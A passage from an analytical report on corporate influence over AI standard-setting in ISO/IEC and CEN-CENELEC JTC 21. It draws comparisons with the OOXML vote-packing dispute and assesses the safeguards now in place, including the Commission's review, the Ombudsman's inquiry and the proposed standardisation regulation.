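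That draft sets security requirements that any product claiming to conform to NLIP must meet. Ecma describes three levels of protection, with rules on authentication, authorisation and the prevention of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It also mentions "ethical-by-design principles". The scope leaves out how to implement the requirements and the internals of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. The text therefore deals with a real but narrow safety subject, the safety of agents' communications.

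JTC 1 is handling the draft itself instead of giving it to SC 42. In the United Kingdom the draft went to a general committee for coordinating information systems, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 26641*, and in Germany to a working group on language processing, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26641* (2026). A sponsor that uses this route may avoid the national AI committees as well as the early drafting stages. Nothing suggests that Ecma chose the route for that reason, and a protocol for exchanging messages could reasonably go to either kind of committee.

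The Linux Foundation's SPDX 3.0, a format for listing what a piece of software contains, went to ISO through the PAS route. The new version also covers AI models and datasets. In the draft that ISO (2026) put to the vote, a supplier can record an AI system's safety risk as serious, high, medium or low. The field is optional, and the draft includes a warning that its categories differ from those of the AI Act. A supplier could enter "low" for a dangerous system and still use the format correctly. ISO's catalogue lists the voting as closed.

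Two more texts went through fast tracks other than JTC 1's. In 2022 ISO and IEC adopted an IEEE standard on handling ethical concerns during system design, using what ISO (2022) calls the "fast-track procedure" in an agreement with partner organisations. The second is Content Credentials, a method of attaching signed information about a media file's origin. Its developer, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is a Linux Foundation project with companies on its steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

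Content Credentials could gain legal importance in Europe. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission began work in November 2025 on a code of practice for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and an ISO-approved method would be an obvious candidate. But the fast track has not gone smoothly. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that this American society for information science voted no, finding the technical details fine but one reference outdated. One DIN entry now lists the project as a committee draft, an earlier stage, without giving a reason.

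None of these texts limits what a highly capable model may do or specifies how to test one for severe dangers. The closest project is a specification for using red teaming to assess generative text systems, including their safety. It is following the ordinary route, and ISO notes that a working group has prepared a draft. A frontier safety standard could go through the fast track, but a consortium would have to write it first.

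In Europe, JTC 21 could directly adopt an international standard that a company had fast-tracked. Corporate Europe Observatory cites CEN-CENELEC figures from 2023, according to which 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. But the adopted text would create no presumption of conformity unless the Commission accepted it as meeting the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 failed that test.

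### Crowds and slow drafting

The late joiners in Sweden could vote as soon as they had paid, and they had only one question to answer at one meeting. AI standards give late joiners fewer opportunities like that. When JTC 21's risk management group had more than 400 requests for reconsideration to get through, people who joined that week could have done little except slow it down.

However, mirror committees still have to settle on a yes or a no. Where a simple majority decides, twenty recruits can overturn a margin of up to 19 votes, and the Dutch AI committee had only 52 listed members. The October 2025 shortcut makes recruiting members more tempting, because the enquiry vote may now be the only one. Where a committee works by consensus, recruits cannot outvote the other members, but they can prevent agreement.

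There is no documented case of companies crowding into an AI committee just before a vote, as they did in Sweden. Anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to fill national bodies with allies. If they do, this is a slower kind of packing, in which the allies join early, learn the subject and help draft the standard. That would be harder to object to than what happened in Sweden, and probably more effective.

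### New countries

Eleven countries became P-members of JTC 1 while it was voting on OOXML, and nine of them voted yes. None of the eleven is among the 25 P-members that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo. Some may still be P-members, since the list covers only one meeting, but their absence fits the suspicion that most had little interest in JTC 1's other work.

With about 25 active members, a few newcomers could change a result. A text that 16 members support and 9 oppose fails with 64%, but two new members voting yes would give it exactly the two thirds it needs. A single newcomer could be enough to block a text, since a vote of 17 to 8 passes with 68% and one more no vote would reduce that to 65%. The second test, which counts all national bodies, limits what a sponsor can gain, since most newcomers could have voted in that count anyway.

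New members might also depend on outside help to judge a draft. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares several groups of countries that could write safety standards for the most capable models, and rates a worldwide membership like SC 42's high on legitimacy but low on expertise. A country with few AI specialists may rely on whoever offers to explain the text, and a multinational with a local office is well placed to offer. Such a country may also have good reasons of its own to join, because AI affects far more people than document formats do.

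A company cannot bring countries from outside Europe into JTC 21. According to ETUC, the committee's plenary in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, and people from Japan and Canada attended only as observers. A company could still encourage a small European country that rarely takes part to vote, but that vote would count for little because votes are weighted by population.

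### Officials above the experts

A vice-president of Norway's national body decided its yes vote after the committee had failed to agree. In the United States, an executive board above the technical committee decided the yes vote. The ISO/IEC voting rules still allow officials above a technical committee to decide a country's vote, because the national body casts the vote and mostly decides for itself how to form its position.

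More officials have a say over standards in Europe. In October 2025, for example, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took control of six drafts from the working groups. No evidence connects a company to that decision, which CEN-CENELEC attributed to the urgent demand for the standards.

According to ETUC, Commission officials assess every requested AI standard before it goes to public enquiry, and their objections led to the major redraft of the cybersecurity text. A company that wants a weak requirement therefore has to get it past the national bodies and then the Commission, whereas OOXML faced no review comparable to the Commission's.

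The Commission used to hire the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards. Ernst & Young works for companies in the industry and has several people in JTC 21. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. That removes the most obvious weakness in the review, though companies can still lobby officials in the ordinary way.

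For the most capable models, persuading the people in charge is almost the only method available, since no national body votes on the EU code of practice. The campaigners reported that providers of general-purpose models had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code, without other stakeholders present. The chairs included academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in the process. Private access gave the providers a chance to influence the text, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

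### Twelve drafts in one winter

No AI draft is nearly as long as OOXML. National bodies had 152 days to review OOXML's 6,000 pages, or about 40 pages a day. SPDX 3.0 has 212 pages, which a reviewer could finish at four pages a day in the eight weeks that SFS allowed for comments on the Ecma security draft. The Content Credentials draft has 165 pages, according to DIN's *Authenticity of Information* (2025).

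The overload now comes from the number of drafts. ETUC's newsletter lists twelve that were out for comment or a vote between late November 2025 and the end of February 2026, with three more due to join them. Some came from SC 42 and some from JTC 21, but in a country with one mirror committee for both, the same people had to review them all. Large companies can divide the drafts among several employees, while an academic or a trade union has to choose which ones to review.

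Deadlines have also affected the content. JTC 21's risk management group set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Another JTC 21 group expected gaps and inconsistencies between the drafts of different working groups, which readers can find only by comparing the drafts.

The Commission's request covered ten subjects and the law set the dates, so nobody had to plan any of this. Ecma bore more responsibility for the result because in 2007 it chose to send a huge text through a short procedure.

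Opponents of a draft can also object in bulk. IBM sent most of the comments the American committee received on OOXML, and a company that wanted to slow an AI standard could file hundreds of reconsideration requests, each of them reasonable. No public record shows who filed the 400 requests on risk management.

### Holding the pen

Holding committee posts is the method that has changed least since 2007. Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee that wrote OOXML, and company employees now serve as editors and conveners for much of SC 42's work.

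Someone with a post in SC 42 can also influence the European text. In 2024, JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, published a progress chart in which more than a third of the committee's drafts had a high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC standards. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want Europe's standards to differ as little as possible from the international ones. Several people the group interviewed recalled experts in JTC 21 announcing that they would discuss a file in SC 42, which excluded colleagues who had no seat there.

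The evidence that committee posts decide outcomes is weaker. ISO/IEC 42001 had a Microsoft employee as editor and still did not become the quality management standard for the AI Act. An editor can choose the starting point, but a committee with enough informed members can move away from it.

To check how much an editor's employer has benefited, someone would have to compare successive drafts with the company's procedures, but the drafts are confidential while work on them continues.

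### A company that wants a no, or a weaker yes

Microsoft needed national bodies to approve OOXML. A company that faces a strict safety rule may be content if they reject the standard, and the voting rules make rejection easier than approval. Thirty-two P-members voted yes or no on OOXML in September 2007. Approval required two thirds of those votes, or 22, so 11 were enough to block it. ISO (2026) still requires at least 75% of all votes cast to approve a draft international standard, so more than a quarter can also block one.

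| Votes cast, without abstentions | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| 32 P-members, as in September 2007 | 22 | 11 |
| 25 P-members | 17 | 9 |
| 69 national bodies, as in September 2007 | 52 | 18 |

By Effi's count, OOXML's opponents had four more P-member votes in September 2007 than they needed.

Blocking is harder than it looks from these numbers, though, because it takes votes against the standard. One member can often prevent a mirror committee from agreeing, but a divided committee may well abstain, as the Dutch did in 2007. Suppose a company deadlocks 11 of the 32 committees and they all abstain. Only 21 votes remain, and 14 are enough for approval, so the company has made the standard easier to pass. To block it, the company would have to persuade those 11 committees to vote no.

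Weakening the text before anyone votes is usually easier than influencing the vote. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had often limited ISO/IEC texts to recommendations. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In a European harmonised standard, only requirements help to create the presumption of conformity, so this kind of weakening works better in SC 42 than in JTC 21.

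A standard can also contain many requirements and still demand little. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk remaining after precautions to be acceptable but sets no level. A standard could set a measurable limit or require the company to follow a procedure for choosing its own. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to concentrate on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every prescribed step against bias in its data but sells a system that still causes harm.

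A committee can have honest reasons to require a procedure rather than a numerical limit. For many AI systems nobody knows the right limit, and a number that suits a medical device may make no sense for a hiring tool. Without evidence for a threshold, a committee may do less damage by leaving it out. A company that wants no threshold at all can make the same argument, so its motives are hard to judge from the text. Weak wording can last a long time because ISO usually revises its standards every five years, as Fort notes, although a committee can start sooner.

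### Does delay help companies?

The suspicion that large technology companies delayed JTC 21 on purpose depends on four claims:

1. Companies save money if the rules for high-risk AI apply later.
2. Lawmakers postpone the rules when the standards are late.
3. Companies in the committees can make the standards late.
4. Some of them do so deliberately.

The first claim is true for many companies. Firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected a compliance specialist to cost about €100,000 a year, so a firm that delays hiring one by 16 months saves about €133,000. It can also sell more systems before the rules begin, and systems sold by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

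Companies want harmonised standards because the presumption of conformity makes compliance cheaper and safer, but this matters only once the rules apply. A company loses little by waiting as long as lawmakers postpone the rules along with the standards, but it is in trouble if the rules take effect before the standards are ready.

So a great deal depends on the second claim. Lawmakers did postpone the rules in 2026, partly because of the missing standards, but they also set fixed dates. Let p be the probability that they would postpone again if the standards were still late, G what a company would gain from that, and L what it would lose by having to comply without standards. Delay is worth it to the company if

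p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the probability of a second postponement has to exceed 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, the probability has to exceed 75%, and if the loss is a quarter of the gain, it only has to exceed 20%. The loss is probably small for a large company with its own lawyers and testing staff, because it can prove compliance in some other way. It is large for a start-up. The companies best able to slow a committee down would therefore also risk the least by doing so.

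The third claim has some support. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and a working group that seeks consensus has to answer every serious objection. But JTC 21 has since put strict time limits on its comment rounds, and the technical boards have shown that they will change the procedure if it takes too long. The Commission can also adopt its own common specifications, so companies that stalled for too long could lose their say in the drafting. That threat is limited because the Commission complains of a shortage of technical experts, and many of the available experts already sit in JTC 21.

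The fourth claim is only a suspicion. Inexperience and a wish for one worldwide standard could also explain the delays, and Bitkom asked openly for a postponement.

AI companies also disagree too much to act together. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the large model developers wanted the AI Act's obligations to fall on the companies that use their models. Those companies had good reason to want the opposite. Testing firms such as DEKRA, which had two people in JTC 21, can sell more assessments once the rules apply. OOXML had opponents as large as IBM and Google, and a single company trying to delay an AI standard could meet similar resistance. There would be less resistance if most large companies disliked the same requirement, because none of them would have a commercial reason to defend it.

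### Do national delegations protect the vote?

National delegations give some protection, because a company has to win support in many countries to win a vote. The Commission seems to value this. It left ETSI, where companies are direct members, out of its request for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions reports that the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

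The same arrangement favours companies with offices in many countries. Google and Meta appear on the British AI committee's list, in addition to the four companies that sit on both the British and the French committees. The Dutch list includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. Shrishak said that in such a company's place, "I would send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere." Several delegations may therefore have heard the same arguments in their own countries, from employees of the same company, before they meet.

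This is a greater problem in working groups than in formal votes, where the company's employees must first convince the other members of each mirror committee. In a working group they speak for themselves and their employers, so they can help form a consensus without first convincing their mirror committees.

A small organisation can usually take part in only one national committee, and its influence there depends partly on how votes are weighted. If ten countries have 180 million people between them and one of them has 80 million, that country's committee controls 10% of the votes under equal voting, as in SC 42, but 44% under voting by population. A seat on the German or French committee therefore carries more weight in JTC 21 than in SC 42, at least in the formal vote. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risks, took part in the November 2025 plenary as a member of a national delegation,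 which gave it a way to influence a country's position that the European consumer and trade union organisations lack. Multinationals can also concentrate on the largest countries, and they can send more people.

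## What safeguards exist, and how well do they hold?

After the OOXML dispute, the Swedish standards body SIS changed its rules so that members must take part in a committee's work before they can vote. If the rule had existed in 2007, it would have kept the 23 newcomers that FFII counted from voting, and the committee would probably have been almost evenly split.

How well such a rule works depends on how much participation it requires. V1 in the United States already required newcomers to attend two meetings, but they could do this quickly once the committee held frequent teleconferences. National AI committees generally meet online once a month, so a two-meeting requirement would delay a newcomer by about two months. A company that knows when a vote is due can recruit earlier. The Swedish rule also applies only in Sweden.

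### What JTC 1 changed

JTC 1 replaced its own Directives with the general ISO/IEC rules and a supplement that adapts them. The table compares the rules on five problems from the OOXML case.

| Problem in 2007–08 | Rule then | General rule now | Would the change have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries became P-members during the ballot | Open membership | Open membership | No change |
| New P-members ignored other work | Loss of status for missing a final vote | Missed committee ballots count too | Only after the OOXML vote |
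| National bodies decided without a consolidated text | 30 days to change a vote, using the old draft and a list of edits | A draft with technical changes normally returns for a final vote | Yes, for the review of the text |
| Abstentions made approval easier | Not counted | Not counted | No change |
| Officials overruled their experts | Left to each country | Left to each country | No change |

The final vote is the most useful change. With a corrected text, national bodies could have checked whether the Geneva changes worked, instead of piecing the standard together from 1,027 responses. However, the JTC 1 supplement can depart from the general rules, so a fast-track text may not get the same treatment as an ordinary one.

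The duty to vote in committee ballots addresses members' failure to vote in SC 34. Under ISO's rules, a participating member (P-member) can lose its status if it misses more than a fifth of a committee's internal ballots in a year, and at least two. But the rule doesn't stop a country from joining for a single vote, because the penalty comes only after that vote has been cast.

South Africa had asked for a stronger rule that would have required a country to participate for a period before voting on a fast-track text. This would have kept the eleven late joiners from voting and made OOXML's first defeat much heavier, but the text would still have passed the final count if the other countries had voted as they did.

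### The Commission's checks

European AI standards go through checks that OOXML never faced, because they gain legal effect only when the European Commission publishes a reference to them.

| Check | When | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Commission observers in JTC 21 | During drafting | Advice on the law, without a vote |
| Reports from CEN and CENELEC every six months | During drafting | Monitoring of progress and participation |
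| Interim review | During drafting | Comments on drafts |
| Assessment of the finished standard | Before citation | Refusal to cite it |
| Formal objection by a member state or the European Parliament | After citation | A request to restrict or withdraw the reference |

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is carried out. Observers attend meetings and explain the law to the experts, but do not draft the standards.

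The six-monthly reports are a weaker check. In them, CEN and CENELEC have to describe how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of small firms and civil society, among others, but a description of these efforts is less useful than a count of who took part. When the Ombudsman asked how many members came from industry, consultancies and other groups, the Commission replied that it held no official statistics.

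The Commission's assessment of the texts is a stronger safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that JTC 21 was writing for the Act. They found problems with the standards' structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together.

For the final assessment, the Commission uses a checklist originally written for outside consultants. Requirements must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. These criteria should catch a clause that lets each company decide how much testing is enough.

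The checklist cannot make a vague law precise, though. The Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the procedure and meets the legal requirements. The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not set a level, so a lenient standard could still pass.

### Does the review come too late?

The complaint about late review is only partly justified for AI standards. An assessment of a finished text can come after years of work, when any major change means repeating part of the process. This was a common problem when the Commission relied on outside consultants, but it now tries to find faults earlier. Its objections to the cybersecurity draft led to a major rewrite before the public enquiry.

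It applies better to the last two checks. If the Commission refuses to cite a weak standard, companies may have no standard shortly before the rules begin to apply, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept the weak one. EN 18286, the finished standard on quality management, went from adoption to citation in about three months. The Commission had followed that text for years, so the short interval doesn't show that its review was superficial.

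A formal objection comes even later, when companies may already be building products to the standard. The Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw a reference it published itself. Trade unions and consumer groups cannot start the procedure and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

These checks are also limited to Europe. The Commission has no comparable power over a text in SC 42, although it can refuse to give that text legal effect in the EU, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

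### What the 2022 amendment protects

Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 amended the EU's 2012 law on standardisation so that only national bodies can make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. This protects the vote on a standard but not its text. EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reported that the provisional agreement Parliament and the Council reached that October aimed to improve the system's governance and integrity.

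The amendment matters most at ETSI, where companies can vote directly on many documents. It would not have hindered the OOXML campaign, because national bodies already cast the votes and companies campaigned inside those bodies' mirror committees. The amendment also makes a seat on a mirror committee more valuable, because it gives national bodies more power. Its protection therefore depends on each country's rules for joining the committee and deciding its position.

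### Two rulings on standards as law

The Commission supervises harmonised standards partly because of two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In one of them, *James Elliott Construction* (October 2016), a dispute over crushed stone used in an Irish building, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* explains that people had previously regarded such standards as self-regulation that courts could not review.

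The Court pointed to public authorities' control over the process, including the Commission's duty to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission later revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for officials who assess standards, and moved the references to standards into the legislative series of the Official Journal.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, which national bodies normally sell. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision because the public had an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of the law.

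The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling gives no right to see drafts, agendas or minutes. On that reading, the public has had a right to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but not the records of how JTC 21 wrote it.

The Court did not settle whether that limit is correct. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. If the Commission is right, the ruling helps people understand the rules they must follow but does not help them change a draft. To seek changes, they have the public enquiry, which shows them the text but not who argued for it.

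### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first tried to obtain the records directly. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted:

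- the affiliations of all experts made public
- consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- minutes and working documents of committees and working groups made public
- a better balance of societal interests in the work

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this position hard to reconcile with the case law.

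The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete because it left out the Commission's mention of its power to endorse or reject finished standards. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail but refused most of the requests for disclosure.

The Commission gave several reasons. It had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. It said that JTC 21's records belonged to CEN and CENELEC, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm those organisations' commercial interests. The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude from JTC 21 the companies that provide AI systems, along with their technical knowledge.

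That last argument is sound, but it answers only part of the complaint. A committee can let a Microsoft engineer take part and still publish the engineer's employer. The claim about documents is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Five officials in the AI Office unit had access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, though the platform did not show affiliations. The Commission already requires reports on participation, so it could presumably ask for figures too.

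In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include different groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for their documents. She asked for a meeting with Commission staff before 16 June.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had subjected their standards to meaningful review, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

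The decision clears the Commission of failing in its duties but does not endorse the balance of interests in JTC 21. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Even if the Commission follows them, it will need the standards bodies to cooperate or a law that obliges them to.

### Would disclosure drive experts away?

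CEN and CENELEC have a good reason for some secrecy. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a competitor's proposal is better if their employer will not read about it. An academic may also want to criticise a large company without starting a public quarrel.

This is a stronger argument for keeping individual remarks confidential than for hiding who sits on the committee. The IETF and 3GPP keep open attendance records, which allowed Baron and Kanevskaia to study their participants, and both still attract many experts. The comparison is imperfect because neither organisation writes standards on discrimination or other fundamental rights issues. Still, many JTC 21 members mention their role on LinkedIn, so they evidently do not mind it being public.

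CEN and CENELEC could also publish the number of experts from each employer without naming the experts. The list would need to group a multinational's subsidiaries together and include consultants' clients, so that readers could see whether several delegations had heard from the same company.

Disclosure mainly helps opponents document committee packing. FFII knew which companies had joined the Swedish committee in 2007, but that did not invalidate their votes. Publishing affiliations would make packing easier to expose, but preventing it would still require a rule on who may vote.

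### The proposed standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law. It had first evaluated the old law and held a public consultation, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a hearing summary from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The proposal would also add transparency and accountability requirements and provide free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories. Including national bodies in the duty matters because they decide the votes. The duty's effect on a mirror committee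 would depend on who pays for the new participants' time, since the membership fee is a small part of the cost of taking part.

The rest of the proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and to set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their claim that a product complies. This could help a start-up waiting for a late standard, but it would also give more weight to early drafts, which a few active experts can shape before most outsiders see them.

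Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can currently write harmonised standards, but a proposal would let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software, because it would make the system more accessible to open source organisations.

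That wider choice could bring in people who understand software better than the traditional bodies do. It could also create a European version of the fast track if a consortium controlled by a few companies could supply texts that national committees had not drafted. The 2022 amendment would offer little protection if those texts did not need the national bodies' approval. Parliament and the Council would therefore need to specify which organisations qualify and who votes in them.

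The association SMEunited warned that the proposal risked reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SMEunited, SBS and the European Builders Confederation support the proposal's objectives but call for stronger representation of small firms. The proposal still has to pass Parliament and the Council, so JTC 21 continues to work under the existing law.

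### When the Commission writes the rules itself

The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The AI Act permits this where, for example, standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights, provided the Official Journal has not already cited a standard for the same requirement. JTC 21 has finished only one of the requested standards, on quality management, and the rest are overdue, so the Commission has grounds to adopt common specifications for most of the requested subjects.

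In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications under the AI Act and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society, wants the Commission to use this power for safety and rights concerns that the standards do not cover. It also suggests that a benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly, and supplement JTC 21's procedural standards with more substantive ones. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), calls the standards system "ill-equipped" to deal with risks to consumers from AI.

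Industry groups objected when the Commission proposed in 2025 to add common specifications to more product laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) argued that they would create a "parallel structure" and undermine cooperation between public authorities and private experts. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warned that unresolved copyright questions could make the specifications less accessible and less compatible with international standards. It also warned of a risk of fragmentation if the EU extended their use before reforming the whole system.

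Some opponents fear that public control would politicise technical work. This is a reasonable worry for a test of computer vision, because officials may know less about the subject than the experts they replace. But deciding how much risk to people's rights is acceptable is a political choice, whoever makes it. Anjinho pointed out in the opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about how companies should design and use high-risk AI. If the Commission made those choices, Parliament could at least question the officials responsible.

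Moving the decision to the Commission would not remove corporate influence. A company would have one institution to lobby instead of dozens of national committees, and the Commission would still need technical advice from people who mostly work in the industry. Political control would not necessarily make the rules stricter either, since elected lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. Common specifications may do the most good as a threat, because a committee that knows the Commission can replace its text has a reason to finish on time and take the legal requirements seriously.

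### What competition law can stop

The Supreme Court's ruling in Allied Tube shows that a company can face damages for packing a standards vote, even when the organisation's rules allow it. European law gives standards bodies a legal reason to keep participation open. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement normally raises no concerns if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms. The guidelines also call for objective and non-discriminatory voting rules, so a standards body can still require newcomers to do some work before they vote, as long as the same requirement applies to everyone.

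Competition law works best against conduct that leaves evidence and hurts an identifiable rival. Allied paid for its recruits' membership and travel, and the maker of plastic conduit could calculate its lost profits. Microsoft's Swedish email is the closest match among the documented OOXML methods. Asking partners to join at their own expense and sending better-prepared engineers to a working group are both much harder to challenge.

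The remedy is also slow. The Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote on plastic conduit, and the Commission's 2008 investigation of Microsoft led to no public decision on the OOXML votes. A court can award damages after that long, but it cannot easily undo a standard that companies have already built into their products. The prospect of damages may still deter a company's lawyers from approving an obvious scheme.

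There may be nobody who could successfully sue over a weak AI safety standard. If one developer used a standard to shut out a competitor, the competitor would have a case much like the conduit maker's. But if the large developers all preferred a weak testing requirement, none of them would lose sales to the others because of it. The harm would fall on people affected by badly tested systems, who would struggle to show both that a clause in the standard had caused their injury and that it restricted competition.
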